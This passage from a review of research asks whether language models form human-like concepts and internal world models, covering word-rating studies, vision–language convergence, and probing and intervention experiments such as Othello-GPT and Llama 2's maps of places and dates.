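People also disagree with one another, so researchers compare a model's score with a human ceiling. Some measure how well one person agrees with another. Others measure how well the averages of two panels agree, which gives a much higher figure because averaging removes individual differences.

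### Ratings of the senses and the body

Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini the questions that people had answered for the two collections of word ratings. Seven of the rating scales were non-sensorimotor, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six concerned the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five concerned action with the legs, hands, mouth, torso and head. The models at first replied to the questions about the senses and action that they had no body, so the researchers asked what "human beings" experience instead.

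GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness and for concreteness, 0.76 for touch, and 0.66 for action with the hand and arm. The researchers also compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between one person and another as the ceiling:

| Kind of scale | Comparisons (scales × models) | No evidence that the model fell below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
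| Non-sensorimotor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six of the sensory and motor successes.

A single scale can mislead, because "pasta" and "roses" may both score high on smell although pasta is much more like noodles. Xu and colleagues therefore ran representational similarity analysis on each group of scales, comparing the distances between words in the models' ratings with those in people's. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the sensory scales than for the non-sensorimotor scales, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for the motor scales. For the two Google models, it was 0.21 to 0.24 lower for both, with no significant difference between sensory and motor. Both families therefore matched people less well on the sensory and motor scales, but only OpenAI's models showed a decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor.

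The concreteness of the words did not explain the pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write down how they move, or that concepts of action depend on having a body. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because a model trained on text lacks both the descriptions and the body.

### Categories and their typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared human categories with clusters in the internal vectors of more than 40 models, which had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The human data come from classic experiments by Eleanor Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and fruit. They clustered each model's vectors with k-means, which looks for a given number of groups with little spread inside each. They scored the match between clusters and categories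 on a measure that gives 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

The vectors that models assign to words before processing any context scored about 0.45 on average, and the best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2vec and GloVe came close to the best scores of recent language models. Fairly simple statistics of text therefore capture a good part of the human category structure.

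People judge an orange to be a typical fruit and a squash to be a poor example of one. For most models, however, the correlation with such typicality judgements was below 0.2. The comparison used vectors from before the models processed any context, so it may understate what the later layers contain.

Shani and colleagues also ask how a set of categories trades brevity against detail. For a set of items $X$ sorted into clusters $C$, they define

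$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \, \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c \rVert^2, \qquad I(X;C) = \log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C} |c| \log_2 |c|$$

The term $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's cluster gives about which item it is. The other term is the spread, the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its cluster $\bar{e}_c$, and $\beta$ sets how much spread counts. Lower values of $\mathcal{L}$ are better. For the person's ratings of the cup, glass, rock and soup, with $\beta = 1$:

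| Grouping | Bits | Spread | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four together | 0 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| cup with glass, rock alone, soup alone | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.63 |
| each alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The middle row shows the best of the fifteen possible groupings. Using one large cluster gives a short description but puts soup in the same category as rocks, and using four separate clusters doesn't shorten the description at all.

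Shani and colleagues report that models' clusters achieve better values of $\mathcal{L}$ than human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because the extra detail helps them reason flexibly. But the measurement favours the models, because it calculates spread in an embedding space, and k-means searches that kind of space for groups with little spread. Human categories did not arise there, and they could look wasteful in a model's space only because people do not use it. The typicality finding does not have this problem, and is better evidence that models miss some of the detail in human concepts.

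### Vectors taken from definitions

Results also depend on where in the network researchers look. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used definitions instead of single words because a word like "bat" can mean two things. They gave Llama 3 70B some examples of definitions paired with words, then a definition such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the vector from which the model predicts "moon". With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. They used models trained only to predict tokens, so training on people's ratings of chatbot answers cannot explain the results.

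The researchers also tested whether the model was just copying from its examples. When the prompt contained only the same definition with a wrong label, such as a capital letter, the model repeated that label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word despite the misleading example.

The vectors from definitions matched human judgements better than ordinary word embeddings did. Their correlation with human similarity ratings on a standard set of word pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText word embeddings. The vectors also placed 91% of objects in the same category as people did. On questions such as how fast a cheetah is compared with other animals, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and feature. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.95.

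In the odd-one-out task, people see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that each object supplies a context for comparing the others. Tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, but milk may go with wine if the third is wine. Choices based on Llama 3's vectors matched people's in 52.4% of cases. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest achievable score is 67.7% because people disagree with one another, so the model covered a little over half the distance from guessing to the maximum. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that it did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture. This may be partly because people saw a particular red mug, while the model had only a definition of a mug.

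Other researchers have used the same task to look for the dimensions behind people's choices. The human collection contains 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects by 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Since 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triples, researchers fit a compact model to the choices. Each object $i$ gets a vector $x_i$ with no negative entries and many zeros, and the probability that people will keep objects $i$ and $j$ together and reject $k$ is

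$$p = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j)}{\exp(x_i \cdot x_j) + \exp(x_i \cdot x_k) + \exp(x_j \cdot x_k)}$$

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues applied this method in 2025 to choices made by ChatGPT-3.5 and by Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts images. They obtained 66 dimensions for each system, which people could easily interpret, for instance as relation to animals or fineness of pattern. Both systems' spaces aligned strongly with the human space and with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human dimensions, which include "metallic or artificial" and "fluid-related or drink-related". Developers can also use these dimensions as a training target. However, the method summarises choices and would produce dimensions for any system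 that chose consistently, so it does not show that either network contains 66 corresponding parts.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give a mathematical reason why predicting tokens might produce human-like concepts. They assume that hidden concepts $c$, such as a topic or a sentiment, give rise to both the context $x$ and the next token $y$, so that

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

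A model that predicts perfectly must reproduce these probabilities. Given further conditions, including that the text nearly determines the concepts behind it, they prove that the model's internal vector is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

The model's vector is a fixed linear transformation $A$ of the log probability of every possible combination of concepts, plus a constant. This result would explain why simple directions in latent space often correspond to recognisable concepts. But the proof assumes that writers produce text from discrete, human-interpretable concepts, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts that text contains enough information to recover them. The transformation can also lose information, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the entries in a model's vector.

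### Listing properties and giving ratings

In most of these studies the researchers choose the questions. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models more freedom by repeating two experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". In the first, each model gave four properties for each of 293 nouns, and a second model sorted every property into one of four categories. The example in the first model's prompt, "sympathy", had one property from each category: "hug" (sensorimotor), "friends" (social), "joy" (internal state) and "sun" (verbal association).

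For each word, the researchers calculated the share of properties in each category, then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the words. To score well, a model must mention feelings for the same words as people do, not just equally often overall. The researchers later asked the models to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 scales, including colour, emotion, morality and time.

| Task | Words | Best model's correlation | Human ceiling |
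|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 abstract | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Give five clues | 236 abstract | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Give five clues | 119 concrete | 0.53 | above 0.9 |
| Rate on 14 scales | 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

In the listing task, models gave many more verbal associations than people and far fewer internal states. They mentioned sensory properties about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better. Llama 3.1 70B ranked first and Qwen3 8B nearly matched it, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26.

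Using a model to sort the properties does not seem to explain the low scores. When the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation changed by 0.014. Translation may have affected the first experiment, whose words were originally German, but the second used English words and gave nearly the same result.

The ceiling is demanding because it compares one panel of people with another. Ten runs of a single model are more like one person answering ten times, and one person would probably fall short of 0.97 too. But individual quirks cannot explain the whole gap. If they did, models from different companies should differ from one another about as much as they differ from people, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that the models resemble one another much more closely. They also describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but in their own results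 the best model reaches only 0.53 for concrete words, so the gap appears there too.

The ratings came much closer to people's. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the main text gives the human ceiling as about 0.89, while the appendix calculates an average of 0.78. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.76, which is close to the human ceiling if the lower figure is used.

The contrast suggests that models can recover how a concept relates to sensation and feeling when a question names the scale, but do not mention this information where people would. In a rating task the model only has to place "justice" on a scale of emotion, whereas in free listing it has to choose among many true things to mention, and training on text favours words that often occur with the given one. A chatbot that answers direct questions about an experience well may therefore leave out the same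 points when nobody asks about them.

Two differences between the tasks probably exaggerate the contrast. First, the rated nouns range from concrete to abstract, so a system can raise its correlation a good deal by making easy distinctions, such as that soup has a taste and justice has none. The listing figures come only from abstract words, where the differences are subtler. Second, listing is a form of writing, so it also reflects style. A person might list fewer feelings when compiling a glossary than in conversation, even with the same concepts in mind.

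For this reason Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal vectors of two smaller models, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They collected features that became active when the model was about to produce certain nouns, and compared the features' activity with human ratings of other words. For most scales, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes higher than the model's own answers.

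The researchers then held a feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7%, the internal-state feature raised internal states by 9.4%, and the sensory feature raised sensorimotor properties by 5.3%. So the information is present in the network and can affect what it writes. But the features don't match their labels exactly. One of the sensory features responds mainly to food, and one linked to movement responds to forceful or momentous events. These features may only track subjects that people associate with the senses and movement, without representing a taste or a movement. The researchers used the steering to check their labels and do not claim that it closes the gap.

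### What training on images changes

Xu and colleagues looked for the effect of images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. In each pair, developers had trained the first model on pictures as well as text, and it improved most on scales closely tied to vision, as expected if pictures help. A scale's correlation with vision in human ratings explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the 18 scales and 26% of the variation in Gemini's. The models improved on touch as well as sight, perhaps because a picture of a surface also carries information about how it feels.

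GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on images. *The Grounding Gap* reports ratings from newer models. On the sensory scales, the ratings from Llama 3.1, a text-only model, correlate with people's ratings at −0.16 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. The text-only Qwen3 8B reaches 0.81, while the vision–language model Qwen3-VL 8B reaches only 0.30. These pairs are not controlled experiments either, but they show that a text-only model can learn to rate sensory properties well and that adding images does not guarantee an improvement.

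Images have done little to help models with action. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.88 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 on the movement scale. Images have not solved the listing problem either, since the leading models with vision all remain far below the human ceiling. If sensorimotor grounding is what these systems lack, images appear to supply mainly the sensory part.

### Do text and vision models converge?

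A vision model that has never processed a sentence offers another way to test whether a language model's space reflects the world. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, compared 14 language models with 14 vision models. Their method resembles the one for extracting bilingual dictionaries that Søgaard, one of the authors, cites elsewhere. They averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of a thing, and a language model's vectors for its name over many Wikipedia sentences. If the columns of $A$ are the picture vectors and those of $B$ the matching word vectors, they looked for the matrix

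$$\Omega = \arg\min_{R} \lVert RA - B \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^{\mathsf T}R = I$$

The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all distances unchanged, so the method works only if the two spaces already have a similar shape. The rotation was fitted on 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest. For the best combination of models, the right word was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 candidates in 64% of cases, among the nearest 10 in about a third, and the very nearest in about one in twenty. Random guessing, matching by word length and frequency, and matching to shuffled words each put it among the nearest 100 less than 1% of the time. Larger language models did better.

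Li and colleagues argue that text and photographs have only the world in common, so language and vision models must have similar latent spaces because both represent the world. But people also shape both kinds of data by choosing what to write about and what to photograph. Human labels defined the picture categories in the test, and the best vision models had learned from such labels too. A vision model trained without labels aligned less well with the language models, but still far above chance, which is stronger evidence for the argument. The similarity could still partly reflect how people divide up the world, which would make it evidence about human concepts as much as about reality.

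Also in 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, images and texts are partial views of one underlying reality, and models converge on a common representation of its statistics as they grow and improve. A usual measure takes $N$ captioned pictures, finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each picture in the vision model and of each caption in the language model, and calculates the average overlap:

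$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{V}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{L}_k(i)|}{k}$$

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and reports that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence consists of coarse correlations, which provide little evidence about cases where small differences in meaning matter.

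*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides comparisons for judging whether a score is high. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, chance gives about 0.01. On pictures with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the best match between a recent vision model and Qwen3 8B was 0.14, so a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average. Two vision models reached 0.54, and two language models about 0.5. With better captions, the match between language and vision models passed 0.3, which was above the caption-matching model CLIP's score but well below the scores for two vision models or two language models.

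The captions also affect whether better language models are more aligned with vision. Herbst and colleagues cite a finding by Koepke and colleagues, from earlier in 2026, that the trend did not extend to newer models. In Herbst and colleagues' own tests on 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and alignment was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with long, careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Skill at mathematical problems was not significantly related to alignment. The convergence therefore seems more closely related to knowledge of what things are like than to general ability.

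*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises another criticism, in which Gröger and colleagues argue that some of the reported alignment may come from chance correlations, which are more numerous in larger representations. Herbst and colleagues repeated their analysis of the careful captions with Gröger's correction, and the correlation of 0.66 remained.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) reject the strong form of the hypothesis. They find that no linear transformation fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist however large the models become. A photograph of a cup may show a chip in the rim that the caption doesn't mention, and a larger language model cannot recover the chip from the caption. The researchers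 also link the mismatch to errors that vision–language models make on tasks people find simple. Incomplete alignment is compatible with the earlier success of rotations, which usually found the right neighbourhood but seldom the exact word.

Convergence may also depend on the training method. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the representation of missing input rather than the input itself. It proves that JEPAs trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Next-token prediction only partly satisfies this condition. A JEPA-trained text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size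 did.

Even if latent spaces converged completely, the question of what their states refer to would remain open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state becomes active for cups and, in poor light, for small vases, it might represent cups and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "cup or small vase" and always be right. The edge-detecting cells illustrate the same problem. A vision model and a language model that shared the state would correlate perfectly under either interpretation. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in particular tasks, which similarity scores do not show.

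## Finding representations of world states inside language models

Similarity scores compare whole latent spaces, so they cannot show whether a network keeps track of a particular situation, such as whether the glass is still whole after "the rock broke the glass". To test for this, researchers first train a probe, a small model that reads a given property off the network's internal vectors. They then intervene by changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes as it should if they represent that property. The best evidence comes from small networks trained on board games, where the researcher knows the exact state of the world after every move. Results from ordinary language models are more mixed, partly because the wording of a text often contains the answer that the probe is supposed to find.

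### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 very short stories about a glass and labels each one by whether the glass ends up broken. The researcher runs every story through a language model and records the internal vector $x$ at the last word, from one chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each entry of $x$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{broken} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

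For example, if a vector has only three entries, $x = (0.5, -1, 2)$, and the probe has weights $w = (1, 0.5, 1)$ and constant $b = -1$, then $w \cdot x + b = 1$, and the probe assigns a probability of 0.73 to the glass being broken. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on 8,000 of the stories and leaves the language model unchanged. The probe is then tested on the other 2,000 stories, so it cannot score well just by memorising its training examples.

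A test score of 95% might still mean little. Most stories about broken glasses contain a word like "broke" or "shattered", and the vector may hold only a trace of that word. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, which is what simple features of the text can already predict, and with a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict at best:

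$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If counting words gives 90% and the ceiling is 100%, a probe at 95% has covered half of the remaining distance.

The probe may also compute things that the network never computed, especially if the probe has several layers. One check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. Another is a control task, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds at this can memorise a lot on its own, so its success with the real labels is weaker evidence about what the network represents.

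Passing all these checks shows only that the information is available. In their 2025 note on world models, Li and colleagues imagine a vector whose first part contains the state of the world, while later layers use only the second part. A probe could read the state of the glass perfectly from the first part, even though that part has no effect on what the model writes.

### Changing the vector

The probe's weights also define a direction in the latent space, and moving the vector along that direction changes the probe's output. In the example, subtracting $0.89w$ from $x$ lowers the sum from 1 to $-1$ and the probability of "broken" from 0.73 to 0.27. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on the altered vector. If the model would have continued the story with someone sweeping up the pieces but now continues it with someone taking a drink, it was using that direction to represent the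 state of the glass. Any large enough change to a vector will disturb the output, so the result is evidence only if the output changes in the way the interpretation predicts.

An early example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that neuron at a high or low value as it generated text.

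### When a network has learned a world model

The 2025 note by Li and colleagues turns these precautions into a definition. It starts from their test of whether a simple function $g$ can read the state of the world, $g(z)$, off an internal vector $z$. Further conditions exclude trivial cases:

| Condition | What has to be true | How it could fail for the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | no equally simple function reads the state off the input | the word "shattered" settles it |
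| Emergent | no equally simple function reads the state off the output | the task was to answer "Is the glass broken?" |
| Causal | the state determines some aspect of the output | later layers ignore it |

The first condition is stricter than it looks. A list of a pendulum's recent angles already contains its speed, which is roughly the difference between successive angles. A network that receives such lists can therefore represent the speed without having learned much.

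For the causal condition, let $f$ be the part of the network that turns $z$ into the output, and let $h$ pick out one aspect of the output, such as whether the story continues with broken glass. The condition requires a function $\varphi$ for which

$$h(f(z)) = \varphi(g(z))$$

The world model is causally complete if $\varphi$ gives the whole output rather than one aspect of it. Li and colleagues do not expect anyone to find a complete world model inside ChatGPT. They also allow a model to be local, meaning that it holds only for some inputs, and think a general-purpose system may have at most a local one. They treat the equations as approximations, so a network could satisfy them fairly well and still rely on rules of thumb for some of its answers.

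### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The definition draws on an experiment that all three of its proposers worked on. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. One move can change squares far from the new disc, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

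The network, which they called Othello-GPT, received only such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and it learned to predict the next token in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its training data did not include the rules or any description of the board, such as the fact that E4 lies next to E5. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

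The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Even at the best layer, linear probes misclassified about 20% of the squares, compared with 27% for a network with random parameters. Probes with two layers misclassified only about 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. This suggests that the network had learned to represent the board in its vectors. But the two-layer probes are nonlinear, so they may have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern again.

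An intervention addressed that doubt. The researchers picked one square and adjusted the network's vector $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the board $B'$ that they wanted:

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading $p(x)$ is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers also use the vectors from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example they show, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it in later layers.

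If the network used the board to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on the edited board, even where they were illegal on the real one. Measured against the edited board, the edit reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. The researchers counted as errors both legal moves missing from the top predictions and illegal moves that appeared there. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the network cannot have been recalling similar positions from its training games.

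The researchers also changed each square in turn to see which squares a prediction depended on. These were mostly the squares that made the move legal, such as the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected when players choose moves to win.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, on 1,000 games not used to train it. With black and white labels, it reached 75%.

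Converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white requires multiplication. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc is mine and $-1$ if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. A linear probe can add weighted entries of a vector but cannot multiply one by another, so it cannot recover the colour from $m$ and $t$, even if the vector contains both. The network's encoding also suits its task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

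This finding made the interventions simpler. To change a square, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every layer.

| Edit | Source | Errors without the edit | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, using a nonlinear probe | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no game can reach | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
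| Remove a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

They found another linear direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting it reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so information about the change of state also affected the predictions.

The board explains only part of the network's behaviour. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But from about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. In the terms of the 2025 note, the board is causal but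 probably not causally complete, and critics argue that a collection of heuristics explains the rest.

### Re-examinations of the Othello board

Some of the original probe scores were less impressive than they looked. Garg trained a predictor on which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, without working out which discs had been flipped. It classified 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, a score that can be achieved without any information about flips. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe reached 99% against a baseline of 81%, closing 92% of the gap to a perfect score. The evidence that Othello-GPT learned the board therefore comes mainly from the later "mine" and "yours" encoding and from the interventions.

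A linear probe for the board consists of 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Nothing in the probe connects "mine on D4" with "mine on D5". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. It converts the network's internal vector into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

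$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\mathsf T} B f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with little more than half the parameters of the ordinary linear probes. Edits based on it left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The vectors for the squares lay on a curved surface that preserved the rows and columns of the board. The probe's design imposes a division into squares and states, but the probe would have been less accurate if that division had fitted the network badly. Othello-GPT's representation therefore seems closer to a person's description of the board than a list of 192 unrelated facts would be.

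Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained each network on two versions of Othello at once. In one experiment, the second version was a variant in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions found with a probe for the ordinary game could edit the board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions, so the network did not represent the board separately for each game. In another experiment, the second version had ordinary rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so that each token stood for a different square. The directions for the two games looked unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but a rotation raised the cosine to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions after the same treatment.

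The scrambled game is a practical example of the permutation argument about reference, because the same internal structure works for two different assignments of tokens to squares. The two games differ in how their tokens connect to that structure at the network's input and output.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that networks with different designs also develop similar representations of the game. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and aligned the models' internal vectors in pairs, much as researchers align word vectors from two languages. Average cosine similarity after alignment ranged from 69% to 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, and as a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on one kind of data cannot solve the grounding problem.

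Their results do not support a claim that strong. The method aligns the networks with each other, not with a board. The networks had also learned from only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral had the highest agreement, 97% on random games, but after that much training each still predicted an illegal move about a third of the time. Networks can evidently agree closely without having learned the game properly, perhaps because they represent the same sequence of tokens in similar ways.

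All these studies concern the state of the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for the rules that govern how it changes. Their linear probes accurately separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the network's internal vector shifts from one move to the next and compares this with the usual distance in legal games. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They left causal tests of whether the network uses these signals to future work.

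The interventions have also encouraged larger claims. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that Othello-GPT acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction. If "understanding" means only having and using such a representation, Ng is right about Othello-GPT, but calling the representation a world model does not by itself justify a stronger claim.

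### Maps of places and dates

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a much larger world in Llama 2, an ordinary language model. They gave it names of places, historical figures, artistic works and news headlines, took the internal vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. Garg later calculated how well the spelling of the names alone predicts the same answers:

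| Names | Spelling alone | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Artistic works | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Spelling predicts location surprisingly well because names contain clues, such as the state in the test string "Iowa's Dallas County". The worldwide probes still closed 70% to 77% of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect 1, so the model's vectors contain much geographic information that the names don't. For New York City, the larger model's probe scored about the same as spelling and the smaller model's scored worse, so these probes provide no evidence of a street-level map.

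Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their results but rejected that conclusion. He argued that correlating a city's location with what people write about it is not the same as having a map, and that researchers had been extracting rough geography from text with much simpler methods since at least 2009. In their 2025 note, Li and colleagues also think more work is needed to show that these maps are learned.

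Marcus's collaborator Ernest Davis suggested a test of whether the model uses its map. The published plot placed a number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean, so one could ask the model how far one of those cities is from a correctly placed city and check whether the answer matches the wrong position. Davis was confident that it would not. The test is sensible, but a correct distance would be hard to interpret, because the misplacement could be the probe's error. A more direct test would move a city's vector along the longitude direction and check whether the model's answers about distance change to match.

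Davis also objected that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the Earth is round. Two places on the equator at longitudes 179 and −179 degrees are 2 degrees apart, but on the line they are 358 degrees apart.

The objection is correct about the probe but less clearly correct about the model. The researchers trained the probe to predict longitude as a single number, so its answers had to lie on a line whatever shape the model's representation had. To look for a globe, they could instead train a linear probe to predict a place's position in three dimensions from its latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\lambda$:

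$$(\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\phi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\phi)$$

With these coordinates, the two places on the equator are close together. If the probe accurately located places on both sides of the 180-degree line, and edits along the probe's directions changed the model's answers about distance, that would be evidence that the model represents a globe and uses it.

### Truth, users and pulleys

Garg applied the same comparison to two other claims about ordinary language models. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Tegmark reported that models represent whether a statement is true along a single direction. Some sets of statements provide little evidence for this, because their wording alone predicts whether they are true. For comparisons between numbers, it does so with at least 97% accuracy. But probes trained on those comparisons also recognised correct Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while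 predictors that used only the wording did no better than chance. Vocabulary shared by the two sets of statements can't easily explain the probes' success.

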